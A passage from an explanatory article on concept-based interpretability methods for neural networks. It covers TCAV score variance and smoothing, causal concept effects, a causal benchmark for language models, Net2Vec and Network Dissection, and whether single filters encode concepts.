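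The CAV itself varies less when it is fitted with more random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau add up the variance of the CAV along all the axes and prove, for several ways of fitting it, that the total falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. Their proof for logistic regression, a common linear classifier, keeps the concept pictures fixed and lets N grow without limit. This fits the usual situation, where labelled examples are scarce and random ones are plentiful. They confirmed the pattern with 10 to 300 random examples on models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text.

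In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N increased, even though the CAV became more stable. They attribute this mainly to "borderline points", inputs whose sensitivity is at or near zero.

In the worked example, suppose the randomness of the CAV gives each of the four sensitivities a standard deviation of 0.1, with errors that follow a bell curve. The sensitivities of photographs A and D, at 0.6 and 0.8, would practically never change sign. Photograph C's, at −0.2, would do so in about 2% of runs, and photograph B's, at 0.1, in about 16%. Whenever B's alone changes sign, the score drops from 0.75 to 0.5. Four times as many random pictures would halve the standard deviation, and B's sensitivity would then change sign in only about 2% of runs. But a photograph with a true sensitivity of zero gets a "yes" in half of all runs,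 however many pictures the analyst adds. Testing more photographs of the class doesn't solve the problem either, because they all share the same CAV, so the sensitivities of borderline photographs can change sign together instead of cancelling out.

The variance of a score averaged over s independent runs falls in proportion to 1/s, so Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing a fixed stock of random pictures among many runs of modest size. For people who need the vector itself, for example to change how a model behaves, they instead recommend using as many pictures as possible in each fit and calculating the CAV as the difference between the average activations of the two sets, as ConEx does. This method gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing time.

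Aslam and colleagues also found that the scores depend on the choice of classifier. Kim and colleagues' original code uses a support vector machine, which places its boundary according to the examples closest to it, so a few unusual random pictures can move it. A difference of averages depends on all the pictures, so it changes less. For Inception V3 networks that detect melanoma, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.25 with support vector machines and 0.12 with differences of averages. In one layer of a network that recognises blond hair, support vector machines gave "necktie" an average score of 0.45 for people who aren't blond, with a standard deviation of 0.34, and the score failed the significance test. Differences of averages gave a score of 1 in every run.

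A stable score can still be wrong, because a method may produce the same misleading direction every time. Aslam and colleagues themselves suspect that differences of averages give worse vectors than support vector machines on ImageNet, and they recommend support vector machines for similarly complex tasks.

### Replacing the yes-or-no count

Borderline photographs are a problem because an arbitrarily small change in sensitivity can turn a full "no" into a full "yes". *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces this jump with a gradual transition. It gives each photograph a vote of Φ(αS), where S is the photograph's sensitivity and α is a positive number chosen by the analyst. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16. A photograph with a sensitivity near zero therefore contributes about half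 a vote.

With α = 1, the sensitivities 0.6, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.8 give votes of 0.73, 0.54, 0.42 and 0.79. Their average is 0.62, compared with the original score of 0.75. If photograph B's sensitivity drops from 0.1 to −0.1, the new score falls only to 0.60, while the original score falls to 0.5.

How to interpret the score depends on α. When α is close to zero, every vote is close to 0.5. When α is very large, the votes approach 0 and 1, as in ordinary TCAV. Setting α to 1 is convenient for an example but arbitrary, because a network whose logits were all ten times as large would give a different score for the same behaviour.

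Schnoor and colleagues prefer to divide each sensitivity by its own standard deviation, which they estimate from the variability of the CAV. If the errors follow a bell curve and the analyst has no prior expectation about the result, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the four votes become 1.00, 0.84, 0.02 and 1.00, and the score is 0.72. Photograph B's sensitivity is small, but the evidence that it is positive is fairly good, so it now counts for most of a vote. This version of the score measures how certain the analyst can be about the signs, but it still doesn't measure how much the concept matters.

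The two groups disagree about how to use a limited number of random pictures. Schnoor and colleagues object to dividing them among several runs because each CAV is then fitted to fewer pictures and is noisier. Splitting the pictures into five sets raises the standard deviation in the example from 0.1 to 0.22. Photograph B would then get a "yes" in 67% of runs instead of 84%, which moves its average vote closer to 0.5. They recommend fitting one CAV to all the pictures and using the smooth score. They also derive a second setting of α that gives the same expected score as averaging several runs, with a variance that is no larger in their model.

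Their experiments on bird photographs, with ten attributes and ten species, support this. They resampled the pictures used to compute each CAV 250 times. The second setting had the lowest variance of the methods they compared, and ordinary TCAV with a single CAV had the highest. So the yes-or-no count should still be averaged over several runs, as Wenkmann and Garreau advise, but the smooth score doesn't need this. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, which suggests that smoothing matters most when a score is interpreted on its own.

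In the bird experiments, a CAV for an attribute may also partly represent a species, because some attributes are much more common in certain species. When Schnoor and colleagues built a second set of CAVs that compared birds with and without an attribute within each species, the scores sometimes differed considerably from those of the first set. More data makes a CAV more precise, but neither more data nor smoothing separates the attribute from the species.

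### Encoded, influential or causal

Saying that a network "uses" a concept can mean three different things, which are easy to confuse. The weakest claim is that the network encodes the concept, meaning that its activations contain enough information to tell whether the concept is present. The evidence for this is the linear classifier's accuracy on held-out pictures. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy was high throughout the network for simple concepts such as colours, but rose in the later layers for objects and people. However, a network may encode a colour without the colour affecting its prediction.

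TCAV tests the stronger claim that the class logit is sensitive to a small movement along the CAV, but this doesn't show that the concept causes the prediction. A derivative describes a tiny step from the current activations, whereas adding stripes to a horse or removing them from a zebra is a large change. The CAV may also point partly towards something else that often occurs with the concept.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define what a causal claim would require. The group includes Kim, the lead author of TCAV. The causal concept effect is the average change in the network's output when someone adds the concept to an image and leaves everything else the same. In symbols, it is

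E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the network's output for image I, C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and E is the average. The "do" marks an intervention, which means that someone sets the concept to a value instead of selecting images that already have that value.

To compare this effect with TCAV, Goyal and colleagues made images of a single red or green bar and trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. They could change only a bar's colour, so they could measure the effect of colour exactly. When each orientation had equal numbers of red and green bars, the network ignored colour, and both the causal effect and the TCAV result were zero.

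They then made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. With enough training data, the network still learned to ignore colour and gave the same answer when a bar switched colour. Colour's causal effect was still zero, but its TCAV score was now 1.0, the highest possible.

Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and orientation probably caused TCAV's error. If most of the green examples are vertical, a classifier can separate green from red partly by orientation. The resulting CAV then points partly towards "vertical", so the logit for vertical bars rises in that direction. Repeating the fit with new random pictures wouldn't reveal the error, because the correlation would be there each time.

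This is strong evidence that a high score doesn't establish a cause, because the researchers knew the right answer and TCAV got it wrong. Likewise, the high score for "female" shows only that the apron logit rises as the activations move towards those of the pictures of women. To find out whether a woman's presence makes the network more likely to predict an apron, one would have to replace the woman in a photograph with a man dressed and positioned in the same way.

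Such edits are difficult with real photographs. Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept, but the generator can learn the same correlations as the classifier. If bicycles and cars often appear together in its training images, it may add a car when it should add only a bicycle. They found that their method could approximate the true effects in several datasets, but they don't guarantee that it will.

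### A causal benchmark for language models

Text is easier to edit than photographs, so Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) used it in *LIBERTy* to test explanations on a larger scale. They built three datasets of texts written by the language model GPT-4o. A model predicts workplace violence from interviews with nurses, a disease from descriptions of symptoms, and the quality of job applicants from their personal statements.

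Each dataset is based on a set of equations that specify how the concepts influence one another. A nurse's age, for example, affects how long she has worked, which affects her seniority. To change one concept, Toker and colleagues give it a new value, recalculate the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again. They keep the random factors the same, including the template and the details of the invented person's life. The difference between a model's outputs for the two texts is the effect of the change. Using artificial texts doesn't undermine the test, because it aims to explain how the model responds to them, not how violence or disease arises in the world.

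The benchmark scores an explanation by the fraction of all concept pairs in which it ranks the concept with the larger true effect first. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

Toker and colleagues tested CAVs in combination with ConceptSHAP, which applies the formula behind SHAP to concepts and divides a model's predictive performance among them. It considers every possible combination of concepts and credits each concept with what it adds. On three models the researchers trained for the tasks, this method averaged 0.44 for workplace violence, 0.33 for disease and 0.45 for job applications, so its rankings were worse than random. For one model that predicted disease, the three most important concepts were sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness, but the method chose dizziness, nasal congestion and weakness.

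The best method overall was a form of matching. It estimates a concept's effect on a text by finding similar texts where the concept has a different value and comparing the model's outputs. It averaged 0.86, 0.88 and 0.78 on the same three tasks. Those averages include two more models, but the gap is about as wide on the three models that both methods explained.

The poor result counts against this way of using CAVs, but not directly against the TCAV score, which Toker and colleagues didn't test. ConceptSHAP uses the vectors to measure how much each concept contributes to predictive performance, while the benchmark ranks concepts by how much they change the output. A concept could change the output a lot without making the model more accurate, so the poor result could come from a fault in the vectors or from the mismatch between these two measures. Computing both ordinary and smooth TCAV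 scores on the same texts would help to distinguish these explanations.

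## How does Net2Vec turn a concept into a vector?

TCAV uses a concept vector to compute a score. Fong and Vedaldi were interested in the vector itself, because its weights show which filters carry information about a concept and in what proportions. Their method, Net2Vec, gives each filter in a layer one weight. It adjusts the weights until the filters' combined activation maps mark the region that people have labelled as, for example, "dog" in a picture.

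One reason Net2Vec combines filters is that some concepts may have to share them. AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 filters, but a network may need to represent far more concepts than that to interpret complex scenes.

### Scoring one filter at a time

Net2Vec builds on Bau and colleagues' Network Dissection procedure, which measures how well a single filter outlines a concept. The procedure requires images in which the concept's exact region is known, and Broden provides these for many of its concepts. Broden's 1,197 concepts include 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. These numbers add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words name both an object and a part. Scenes and textures have no outlines, and excluding them leaves 682 concepts. The average scene has only 38 example images and the average object 491, while the average colour has 59,250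 because every pixel has a colour label.

The first step is to run every image through the network and record the filter's activation at every position. A filter in AlexNet's fifth layer has 169 positions per image, so Broden's roughly 60,000 images produce about 10 million activations. Bau and colleagues then choose a threshold that the filter exceeds only 0.5% of the time. About 50,000 activations pass, which is less than one per image on average. Each filter has its own threshold, so filters with generally large activations have no advantage.

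Next, they enlarge the coarse activation map to the size of the labelled image, using bilinear interpolation, which fills in each new point with a weighted average of its nearest neighbours. The points above the threshold form the filter's mask. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of this mask and the labelled region, added up over many images:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

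Here M_k(x) is the mask of filter k on image x, L_c(x) is the region labelled with concept c, and the vertical bars denote the number of pixels. Because the pixel counts are summed over images before dividing, large regions count for more than small ones. Suppose the overlap is 90 pixels out of a union of 100 in one image and 0 out of 10 in another. The score is 90/110 = 0.82, whereas the average of the two images' separate scores is 0.45.

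Bau and colleagues call a filter a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since a mask and a labelled region with the same total area reach it when only about 8% of each overlaps the other. They report that using other thresholds changes the number of detectors in each network but not which networks have more.

The resulting labels were reasonable for deep layers. Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that most activated each filter of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and asked whether a label described most of them. For the fifth-layer filters that people could interpret, they accepted 71% of the procedure's labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, people accepted only 37% of the procedure's labels, because Broden has too few words for the simple patterns those filters detect.

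The fixed threshold also limits how high a score can be. A filter's mask covers roughly 0.5% of the dataset's total area. If grey covers 10% of that area, even a filter whose mask lay entirely on grey would have an IoU of only 0.05. A combination of filters can cover much more. This gives combinations an advantage on common concepts that comes from the scoring procedure, not from how the network encodes the concept.

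Fong and Vedaldi made three changes to Bau and colleagues' procedure. They apply the threshold before enlarging the map, so that single-filter masks are comparable with the combined masks that Net2Vec produces. To save time, they also enlarge the map without aligning each cell to the centre of the image patch it depends on. Finally, they choose the best filter for a concept on the training images and report its score on separate validation images, whereas Bau and colleagues used the same images for both. This matters because, with 256 filters to choose from, one may match a concept's regions well by luck, and its score on new images would then be lower.

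Their formula also differs from the original in which images it covers, though they don't list this difference. Bau and colleagues add up the areas over all images that have at least one label from the concept's category, such as "object", while Fong and Vedaldi include only images that contain the concept. A filter's score for "horse" therefore isn't penalized if the filter marks a cow in a picture without horses. A high score shows that the filter finds the horse within pictures of horses, but not that it can tell horses from cows.

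### Learning a weight for every filter

Net2Vec's own contribution is to combine the masks of all the filters in a layer. For each concept, it learns a list of weights w, one per filter, and predicts a mask with the formula

M(x; w) = σ( Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k] )

A_k(x) is the activation map of filter k on image x, and T_k is the filter's threshold. 1[…] equals 1 at positions where the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere. The formula multiplies each map of ones and zeros by its filter's weight and adds the results. A position belongs to the final mask if the sigmoid σ of its total is above 0.5, which happens when the total is above zero.

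Giving one filter a weight of 1 and all the others 0 reproduces the single-filter mask. A combination can therefore match the best single filter on the training images if training works well, though it may do worse on new images.

Suppose an image has just six positions, the concept occupies positions 1, 2 and 3, and the layer has three filters. Filter A exceeds its threshold at positions 1 and 2, B at 3 and 5, and C at 5 and 6. Filter A overlaps the concept at two positions, and together they cover three, so its IoU is 2/3. Filter B has an overlap of one position out of four, or 1/4. Filter C misses the concept completely and scores 0. With the weights (1, 1, −2), the three filters together recover the concept exactly:

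| Position | Concept? | A | B | C | Weighted sum | Sigmoid | In the mask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | yes |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | yes |
| 3 | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | yes |
| 4 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | no |
| 5 | no | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 | no |
| 6 | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 | no |

Filter C never responds to the concept, so a search for the best single filter would never pick it. C is still useful in combination with filters A and B. Those two alone would wrongly mark position 5, giving an IoU of 3/4, and C's negative weight removes that error.

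The list of weights is the concept vector. To compare the vectors of different concepts, Fong and Vedaldi scale each one to a length of 1. The vector (1, 1, −2) has a length of √6, or about 2.45, so it becomes (0.41, 0.41, −0.82). Scaling doesn't change the mask, because dividing all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of any total.

Any weights solve the example as long as A's and B's are positive and C's is negative and large enough to outweigh B's. The weights (5, 1, −2) give the same mask as (1, 1, −2), but the cosine similarity between the two vectors is only 0.75. The same thing can happen with real data when many filters respond to overlapping patterns. The concept vector then depends partly on the training run.

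### Training the weights

Net2Vec's training keeps the network frozen and changes only the concept's weights, in small steps that reduce a loss. A loss is a number that measures how far the predicted mask is from the labelled region. In the text of their paper, Fong and Vedaldi call theirs a binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. The formula they printed is slightly different. With a missing bracket restored, it is

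L₁ = −(1/N) Σ [ α · M · L_c + (1 − α) · (1 − M) · (1 − L_c) ]

The sum covers all the pixels of the N training images that contain the concept. L_c is 1 for pixels in the labelled region and 0 for the rest, and M is the prediction for the pixel. The number α is 1 minus the average share of the image that the concept covers.

If a concept covers 5% of the image on average, α is 0.95, so a missed concept pixel adds 19 times as much to the loss as a wrongly marked background pixel. An empty mask would be right for 95% of the pixels, so without this weighting, training might produce one. But with the weighting, marking any pixel that has more than a 5% chance of belonging to the concept lowers the expected loss, so masks for small concepts will tend to be too big.

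A true cross-entropy has log M and log(1 − M) where this formula has M and 1 − M. Fong and Vedaldi left out the logarithms in both the preprint and the published paper. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, derived a version of the loss from Net2Vec's source code, and theirs has no logarithms either. So Fong and Vedaldi probably used the formula as printed and misnamed it "cross-entropy". Schwalbe and Schels also tried the weighted loss with logarithms and found it numerically unstable.

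The difference matters most for badly wrong predictions. Suppose a pixel belongs to the concept but the current weights give it a value of 0.01. Leaving α aside, the cross-entropy would fall at a rate of 0.99 as the pixel's weighted sum increased. The loss without logarithms would fall 100 times more slowly, at a rate of 0.0099. Training with the loss without logarithms therefore does little to correct the worst errors, though a few mislabelled pixels also do less harm.

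Fong and Vedaldi minimise the loss with stochastic gradient descent, which computes the gradient on a small batch of images, changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats with the next batch. They use batches of 64 images and go through the training images 30 times, with a learning rate (step size) of 0.0001. They also use a momentum of 0.9, so each step carries over most of the previous one, which smooths out differences between batches.

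Net2Vec does this for all five convolutional layers of AlexNet, so each of the 682 concepts has a separate vector in every layer. Each vector has one weight per filter, so its length depends on the layer. In the version of AlexNet used, the first layer has 64 filters instead of the original 96, and the fifth has 256. The paper also applies the method to later layers of two other classifiers, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, and to five AlexNets trained on tasks without human labels, such as tracking objects in videos.

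Small concepts are hard to learn in the deeper layers. Each of the 169 cells in AlexNet's fifth layer corresponds to about 0.6% of the image, so an object that fills less than 1% of the image takes up fewer than two cells. According to Fong and Vedaldi, training is difficult and unstable for such concepts. When a concept has only 10 to 100 training images, the 256 weights can also overfit them.

### Classifying whole images

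Fong and Vedaldi also trained vectors on an easier task, deciding whether an image contains the concept at all. This needs no outlines, so it works for scenes and textures too. They left out eight scenes that had no validation images, which leaves 1,189 concepts. The formula is

f(x; w, b) = σ( b + Σ_k w_k · Ā_k(x) )

Here Ā_k(x) is the average of filter k's activations over all positions in image x. Unlike the segmentation version, the classification version uses the activations themselves instead of ones and zeros, and adds a constant b. Averaging discards where the filter responded and whether the response was strong in one place or weak everywhere. In AlexNet's fifth layer, an activation of 16.9 in one cell and zero in the other 168 has the same average as 0.1 in every cell.

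Most concepts appear in only a small fraction of the images, so a classifier that always answered "no" would usually be right. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi draw images with and without the concept equally often during training and measure accuracy on a balanced validation set, where guessing would score 50%. *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'* gives the loss for this task as an ordinary cross-entropy with logarithms, but the printed formula is missing a minus sign. The learning rate is 0.1 for the first half of training and 0.01 for the second, and the other settings are the same as for segmentation.

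Segmentation and classification can give the same concept different vectors. In segmentation, the pixels to reject come from the same pictures as the concept, so a "sheep" vector that also detects the grass around the sheep makes errors. In classification, grass is useful evidence for sheep, and Fong and Vedaldi found that the classification vectors were more sensitive to an object's usual surroundings.

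### Keeping only the largest weights

To find out how many of the 256 filters are needed to recognise a concept, Fong and Vedaldi rank the filters by the absolute value of their weights and keep the top F. They then train new weights for these filters alone, because the old weights were chosen to work with all the others. They repeat this with 16 values of F from 1 to 128 for classification, and with 11 values from 1 to 224 for segmentation. If performance stops improving at F = 20, for example, about 20 filters are enough.

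This is a quick way to choose filters, but it doesn't always find the best ones. In the example with three filters, C has the largest weight, so it would be chosen for F = 1. On its own, C is useless, because a positive weight would mark positions 5 and 6 and a negative weight would mark nothing. Filter A, with a score of 2/3, would be a much better choice. Fong and Vedaldi report that in a few cases the filter with the largest weight was not the best single filter. The number of filters found this way is therefore an upper estimate, because a smaller set chosen differently might do equally well.

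In classification, the size of a weight also depends on the scale of the filter's activations. A filter whose activations are typically ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect, so the ranking can favour filters with small activations. Segmentation avoids this because its thresholded maps contain only ones and zeros.

### How Net2Vec differs from TCAV

The Net2Vec and TCAV groups developed their methods in parallel, as Schwalbe (2022) points out in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of more than 30 related methods. Both methods freeze a trained network and fit a linear model to one of its layers. But TCAV's classifier has a separate weight for each filter at each position, while Net2Vec uses the same filter weights at every position.

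Because Net2Vec shares its weights across positions, an example of a wheel on the left also helps it recognise a wheel on the right. TCAV's classifier has to learn the two separately, which is a drawback with only 30 pictures. However, TCAV can represent an arrangement, such as blue at the top and green at the bottom, which shared weights can't. To save memory, some later versions of TCAV first average each activation map, as Net2Vec's classification version does.

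The methods also require different labels. TCAV needs only pictures that show the concept, while Net2Vec's segmentation version needs an outline of the concept in every training picture, which takes far more work. In return, this version shows where in a new image the layer's activations indicate the concept. Schwalbe notes in a review that this location is hard to recover from image labels alone.

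Another difference comes from the threshold. TCAV's vector is a direction in activation space, so we can measure how a prediction changes when the activations move along it. Net2Vec's segmentation vectors, unlike its classification vectors, apply their weights to activations that have been thresholded to ones and zeros. A small increase in an activation usually leaves these values unchanged, so a segmentation vector isn't strictly a direction in which the activations can move.

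The most important difference is that Net2Vec examines how a layer encodes a concept, while TCAV tests whether a class score depends on the concept. Deleting all the layers above the one being studied would not change Net2Vec's vectors, but TCAV needs those layers to compute its gradients.

### What later users changed

Much of the later work on Net2Vec came from researchers concerned with the safety of self-driving cars. Schwalbe and Schels wanted evidence that a network represents the concepts its task requires. They wanted to use it in a safety case under ISO 26262, a standard for the electronics in road vehicles. They tested a small network that recognises German traffic signs. A network that reads speed limits should be able to recognise digits, so they looked for vectors that represent digits.

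A single position in the activation map was not enough to identify a digit, because each position depends on only part of the image, and the lower halves of a 3 and a 5 look the same. Schwalbe and Schels therefore gave the classifier a window of 3 by 4 positions, with separate weights for each position, and trained it to predict whether the digit was at the window's centre. The larger window supplies more context, but vectors from windows of different sizes have different lengths, so they cannot be compared directly.

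Schwalbe and Schels also compared losses. With random starting weights, the weighted loss without logarithms reached an average IoU of 0.14 over ten runs for the digit 3, while a loss based directly on the IoU reached 0.33. When Schwalbe and Schels first trained the weights on the simpler task of telling windows with the digit from windows without it, ordinary cross-entropy did best, with an IoU of 0.47. The quality of a concept vector depends heavily on the training method, so a low score doesn't prove that the network fails to encode the concept.

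Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, adapted Net2Vec to larger networks and to body parts, which matter for detecting pedestrians. For parts, the original method had average IoU scores below 0.05. Schwalbe points out that marking every pixel in the image can give such scores. This fits the weighting in Net2Vec's loss, where marking every pixel gives exactly half of the best possible result for a concept that covers 5% of an image.

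Schwalbe replaced this loss with the Dice loss,

1 − 2 Σ M · L_c / (Σ M + Σ L_c)

which is 0 for a perfect mask and 1 for a mask that misses the concept completely. Marking everything when the concept covers 5% of the image gives 1 − 0.1/1.05 = 0.90, close to the worst value. Together with smaller batches, larger steps and a different optimiser, this fixed the problem.

The same study dropped the thresholds because calculating them requires holding the activations for the whole dataset in memory at once, which isn't feasible for large networks. Leaving them out made no noticeable difference to the results. The remaining operation is a 1 by 1 convolution, a filter that covers a single position and has one weight for each activation map, plus a constant. Without thresholds, the weights apply to the activations themselves, so the vector is again a direction in activation space.

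Schwalbe used this version to check whether three networks, including Mask R-CNN, an object detector much larger than AlexNet, represent nearby and distant people in the same way. A pedestrian detector that recognised legs only at close range would be dangerous. Schwalbe estimated people's sizes in the images from the positions of their joints, sorted them into size groups, and trained separate vectors for each group. In the layers that encoded the concepts best, these vectors had cosine similarities above 0.7 with the vector trained on all sizes. Training on one size alone sometimes even lowered the score for that size.

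These results suggest that the networks represent legs at different distances in largely the same way, though not identically, since a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees between the vectors. Some of this difference may come from the labels rather than the networks, because most of the outlines were rough lines or dots drawn along the body from the marked joints.

Repeated training runs for one concept can also produce different vectors, as the example with three filters suggests. In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) therefore train 15 classifiers for each concept, scale their vectors to length 1 so that longer ones don't count for more, and average them. The averaged vector performed as well as a typical single run or slightly better. For eyes, the vectors from single runs had an average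 cosine similarity to the averaged vector of only about 0.80 in one layer of VGG16, but 0.98 in another network, ResNeXt-50.

Rabold and colleagues then used the masks to describe what a network had learned about the arrangement of a face. They trained networks to tell normal faces from faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places, and located these parts with the concept vectors. From the positions, a program that searches for logical rules found that VGG16 counts an image as a face if the nose is above the mouth and another part is above the nose. This rule gave the same answer as the network for 99.6% of 1,998 test images. The faces were artificial and varied in little except the arrangement, so a match this close would be much harder to get with ordinary photographs. The network could also reach the same answers in another way, so the match doesn't show that it uses this rule.

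## Does a single filter stand for a concept?

Net2Vec gives every filter in a layer a weight for each concept, which would be unnecessary if each concept had its own filter. Fong and Vedaldi think most concepts are distributed, meaning that several filters encode a concept together and each filter helps to encode several concepts. Some filters do seem to detect a single concept. Bau and colleagues begin with examples from earlier research, including a unit that detects table lamps and another that detects bicycle wheels, but Fong and Vedaldi object that such examples are the easy cases.

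### How well do words fit single filters?

Bau and colleagues' human ratings are the most direct evidence for the single-filter view. The labels fitted best in the deepest convolutional layer of the AlexNet they tested, which had learned to recognise places:

| Layer | Filters people could interpret | Network Dissection's labels accepted | Human-written labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 37% | 82% |
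| 2 | 126 of 256 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 71% | 91% |

The percentages leave out the filters that people couldn't interpret. If we count those as failures too, Network Dissection gives a good label to about 54% of the filters in the fifth layer and 22% in the first.

Some of the failures come from the vocabulary rather than the filters. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) breaks the ratings down by type of concept. For texture filters in the fifth layer, people accepted 96% of the human-written labels but only 39% of the automatic ones. These filters have a recognisable meaning, but the automatic labels often described it wrongly.

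### What happens when the filters are mixed at random?

Even perfect labels wouldn't show that filters are special, because other directions in activation space might be just as easy to label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues argued this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They collected the images that most strongly activated single units of AlexNet and of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, then did the same for random mixtures of units. The images in each set shared a feature, such as the same kind of curved stroke in digits. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual units.

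Bau and colleagues tested whether single filters match concepts better than random mixtures of filters do. They applied a random rotation to the fifth layer of their AlexNet, replacing the 256 axes of its activation space with 256 new ones. The new axes are still at right angles to one another, but each mixes all the filters. When they scored these mixtures as if they were filters, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

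The rotation doesn't destroy any information, since the next layer could rotate the activations back. Zhou and colleagues checked that a network can learn from the rotated activations. They froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones, which raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on places and one on objects. Both networks lost concept detectors, and the places network lost more because it had more to begin with.

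This is strong evidence against the claim that random directions are as meaningful as units. The rotated layer contains the same information as the original, and Bau and colleagues scored both in the same way. Szegedy and colleagues judged directions by eye, from the images that activated them most strongly. Similar photographs tend to produce similar activations, so the top images for almost any direction will probably have something in common. Zhou and colleagues found a random mixture whose top images consistently showed heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single filter for heads.

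### Why filters can be special

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that the result depends on the network's design. Their explanation starts with ReLU, the step that replaces negative numbers with zero.

ReLU acts on each unit separately, so it distinguishes the units' own axes from mixtures of them. Swapping two units or doubling one of them has the same effect before or after ReLU, but mixing them does not. Suppose their totals before ReLU are 1 and −1. If we first replace the totals with their sum and difference, we get 0 and 2, and ReLU leaves both unchanged. If we apply ReLU first, the totals become 1 and 0, and their sum and difference are both 1.

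Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, where ReLU follows the layer, rotation reduced the share of units that matched a concept. When they removed that ReLU and retrained the network, rotation made no difference. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network also without a ReLU there, rotation increased the share. However, before rotation, both networks without the ReLU had far fewer matching units than the ordinary ResNet-50.

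Training techniques also affect the number of concept detectors. Bau and colleagues found far fewer in an AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training. They suspect that batch normalisation lets the axes rotate more easily as the network learns. Losing the detectors did not reduce accuracy, which was slightly higher than the original network's.

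### Too many concepts for the filters

Fong and Vedaldi argue for the distributed view on the grounds that a network usually needs more concepts than it has filters, so it must represent at least some of them with combinations of filters. For example, if every filter in AlexNet's fifth layer stood for exactly one concept, the layer could represent at most 256 of the 1,197 concepts in Broden.

The argument is plausible, but nobody knows how many of Broden's concepts AlexNet needs. It may not need some of them, in which case each of the others could have its own filter. Bau and colleagues found partial support for the argument when they tripled the number of filters in the fifth layer to 768 and many more concepts got a detector. This suggests that a shortage of filters had left some concepts without one. But increasing the number to 1,024 or 2,048 didn't significantly increase the number of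 concepts with detectors, so a shortage of filters can't be the whole explanation. The wider network also lacked AlexNet's fully connected layers, so the number of filters wasn't the only difference between the two networks.

### Do combinations do better?

To test the distributed view directly, Fong and Vedaldi compared the best single filter for each concept with a learned combination of all the filters in the layer. This is the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well on new images:

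| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Combining filters raised the IoU by up to 0.4 and classification accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. Even colours, which one might expect a single filter to handle, did up to four times as well with combinations.

A combination of filters can always copy the best single filter, so it does worse only when the training goes wrong. Training problems are a simpler explanation for the falling segmentation figures than a greater reliance on single filters in deeper layers. Most of the segmentation failures were concepts with only 10 to 100 training images or objects that fill less than 1% of the picture, and such small objects are hardest to learn in the deeper layers. Of the 133 classification failures that Fong and Vedaldi examined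 in the fifth layer, 103 were concepts with at most 20 training images, and all but one had fewer than 100.

The gains from combining filters also need some caution. In segmentation, the fixed threshold keeps a single filter's mask too small to cover a common colour. Classification has no such limit, and combinations still did better than single filters. But a classifier can use anything that tends to appear with a concept, such as grass with sheep, so the gain shows that other filters carry useful information but doesn't show that they all encode the concept itself.

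### How many filters does a concept need?

Fong and Vedaldi also restricted the combinations to the filters with the largest weights. In segmentation, average performance in the fifth layer peaked at about 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In classification, most types of concept stopped improving at around 50 filters, though scenes needed only about 15 and materials needed many more.

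For parts and materials, adding filters beyond the peak made segmentation worse, because there were more weights to learn and training became less stable. The peak is therefore the number of filters that training could use well, and the network itself may use more. For colours, the number is probably high because the masks are small and many of them together can cover a large area.

The averages also hide big differences between concepts. Fong and Vedaldi found that segmentation kept improving with more filters for "airplane" and "sofa", but peaked with only a few filters for "bird" and "cow". A single filter did best for "bottle" and "chair", but still scored poorly. They attribute this to overfitting and to the bottle and chair images coming from more than one source.

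### One filter for several concepts

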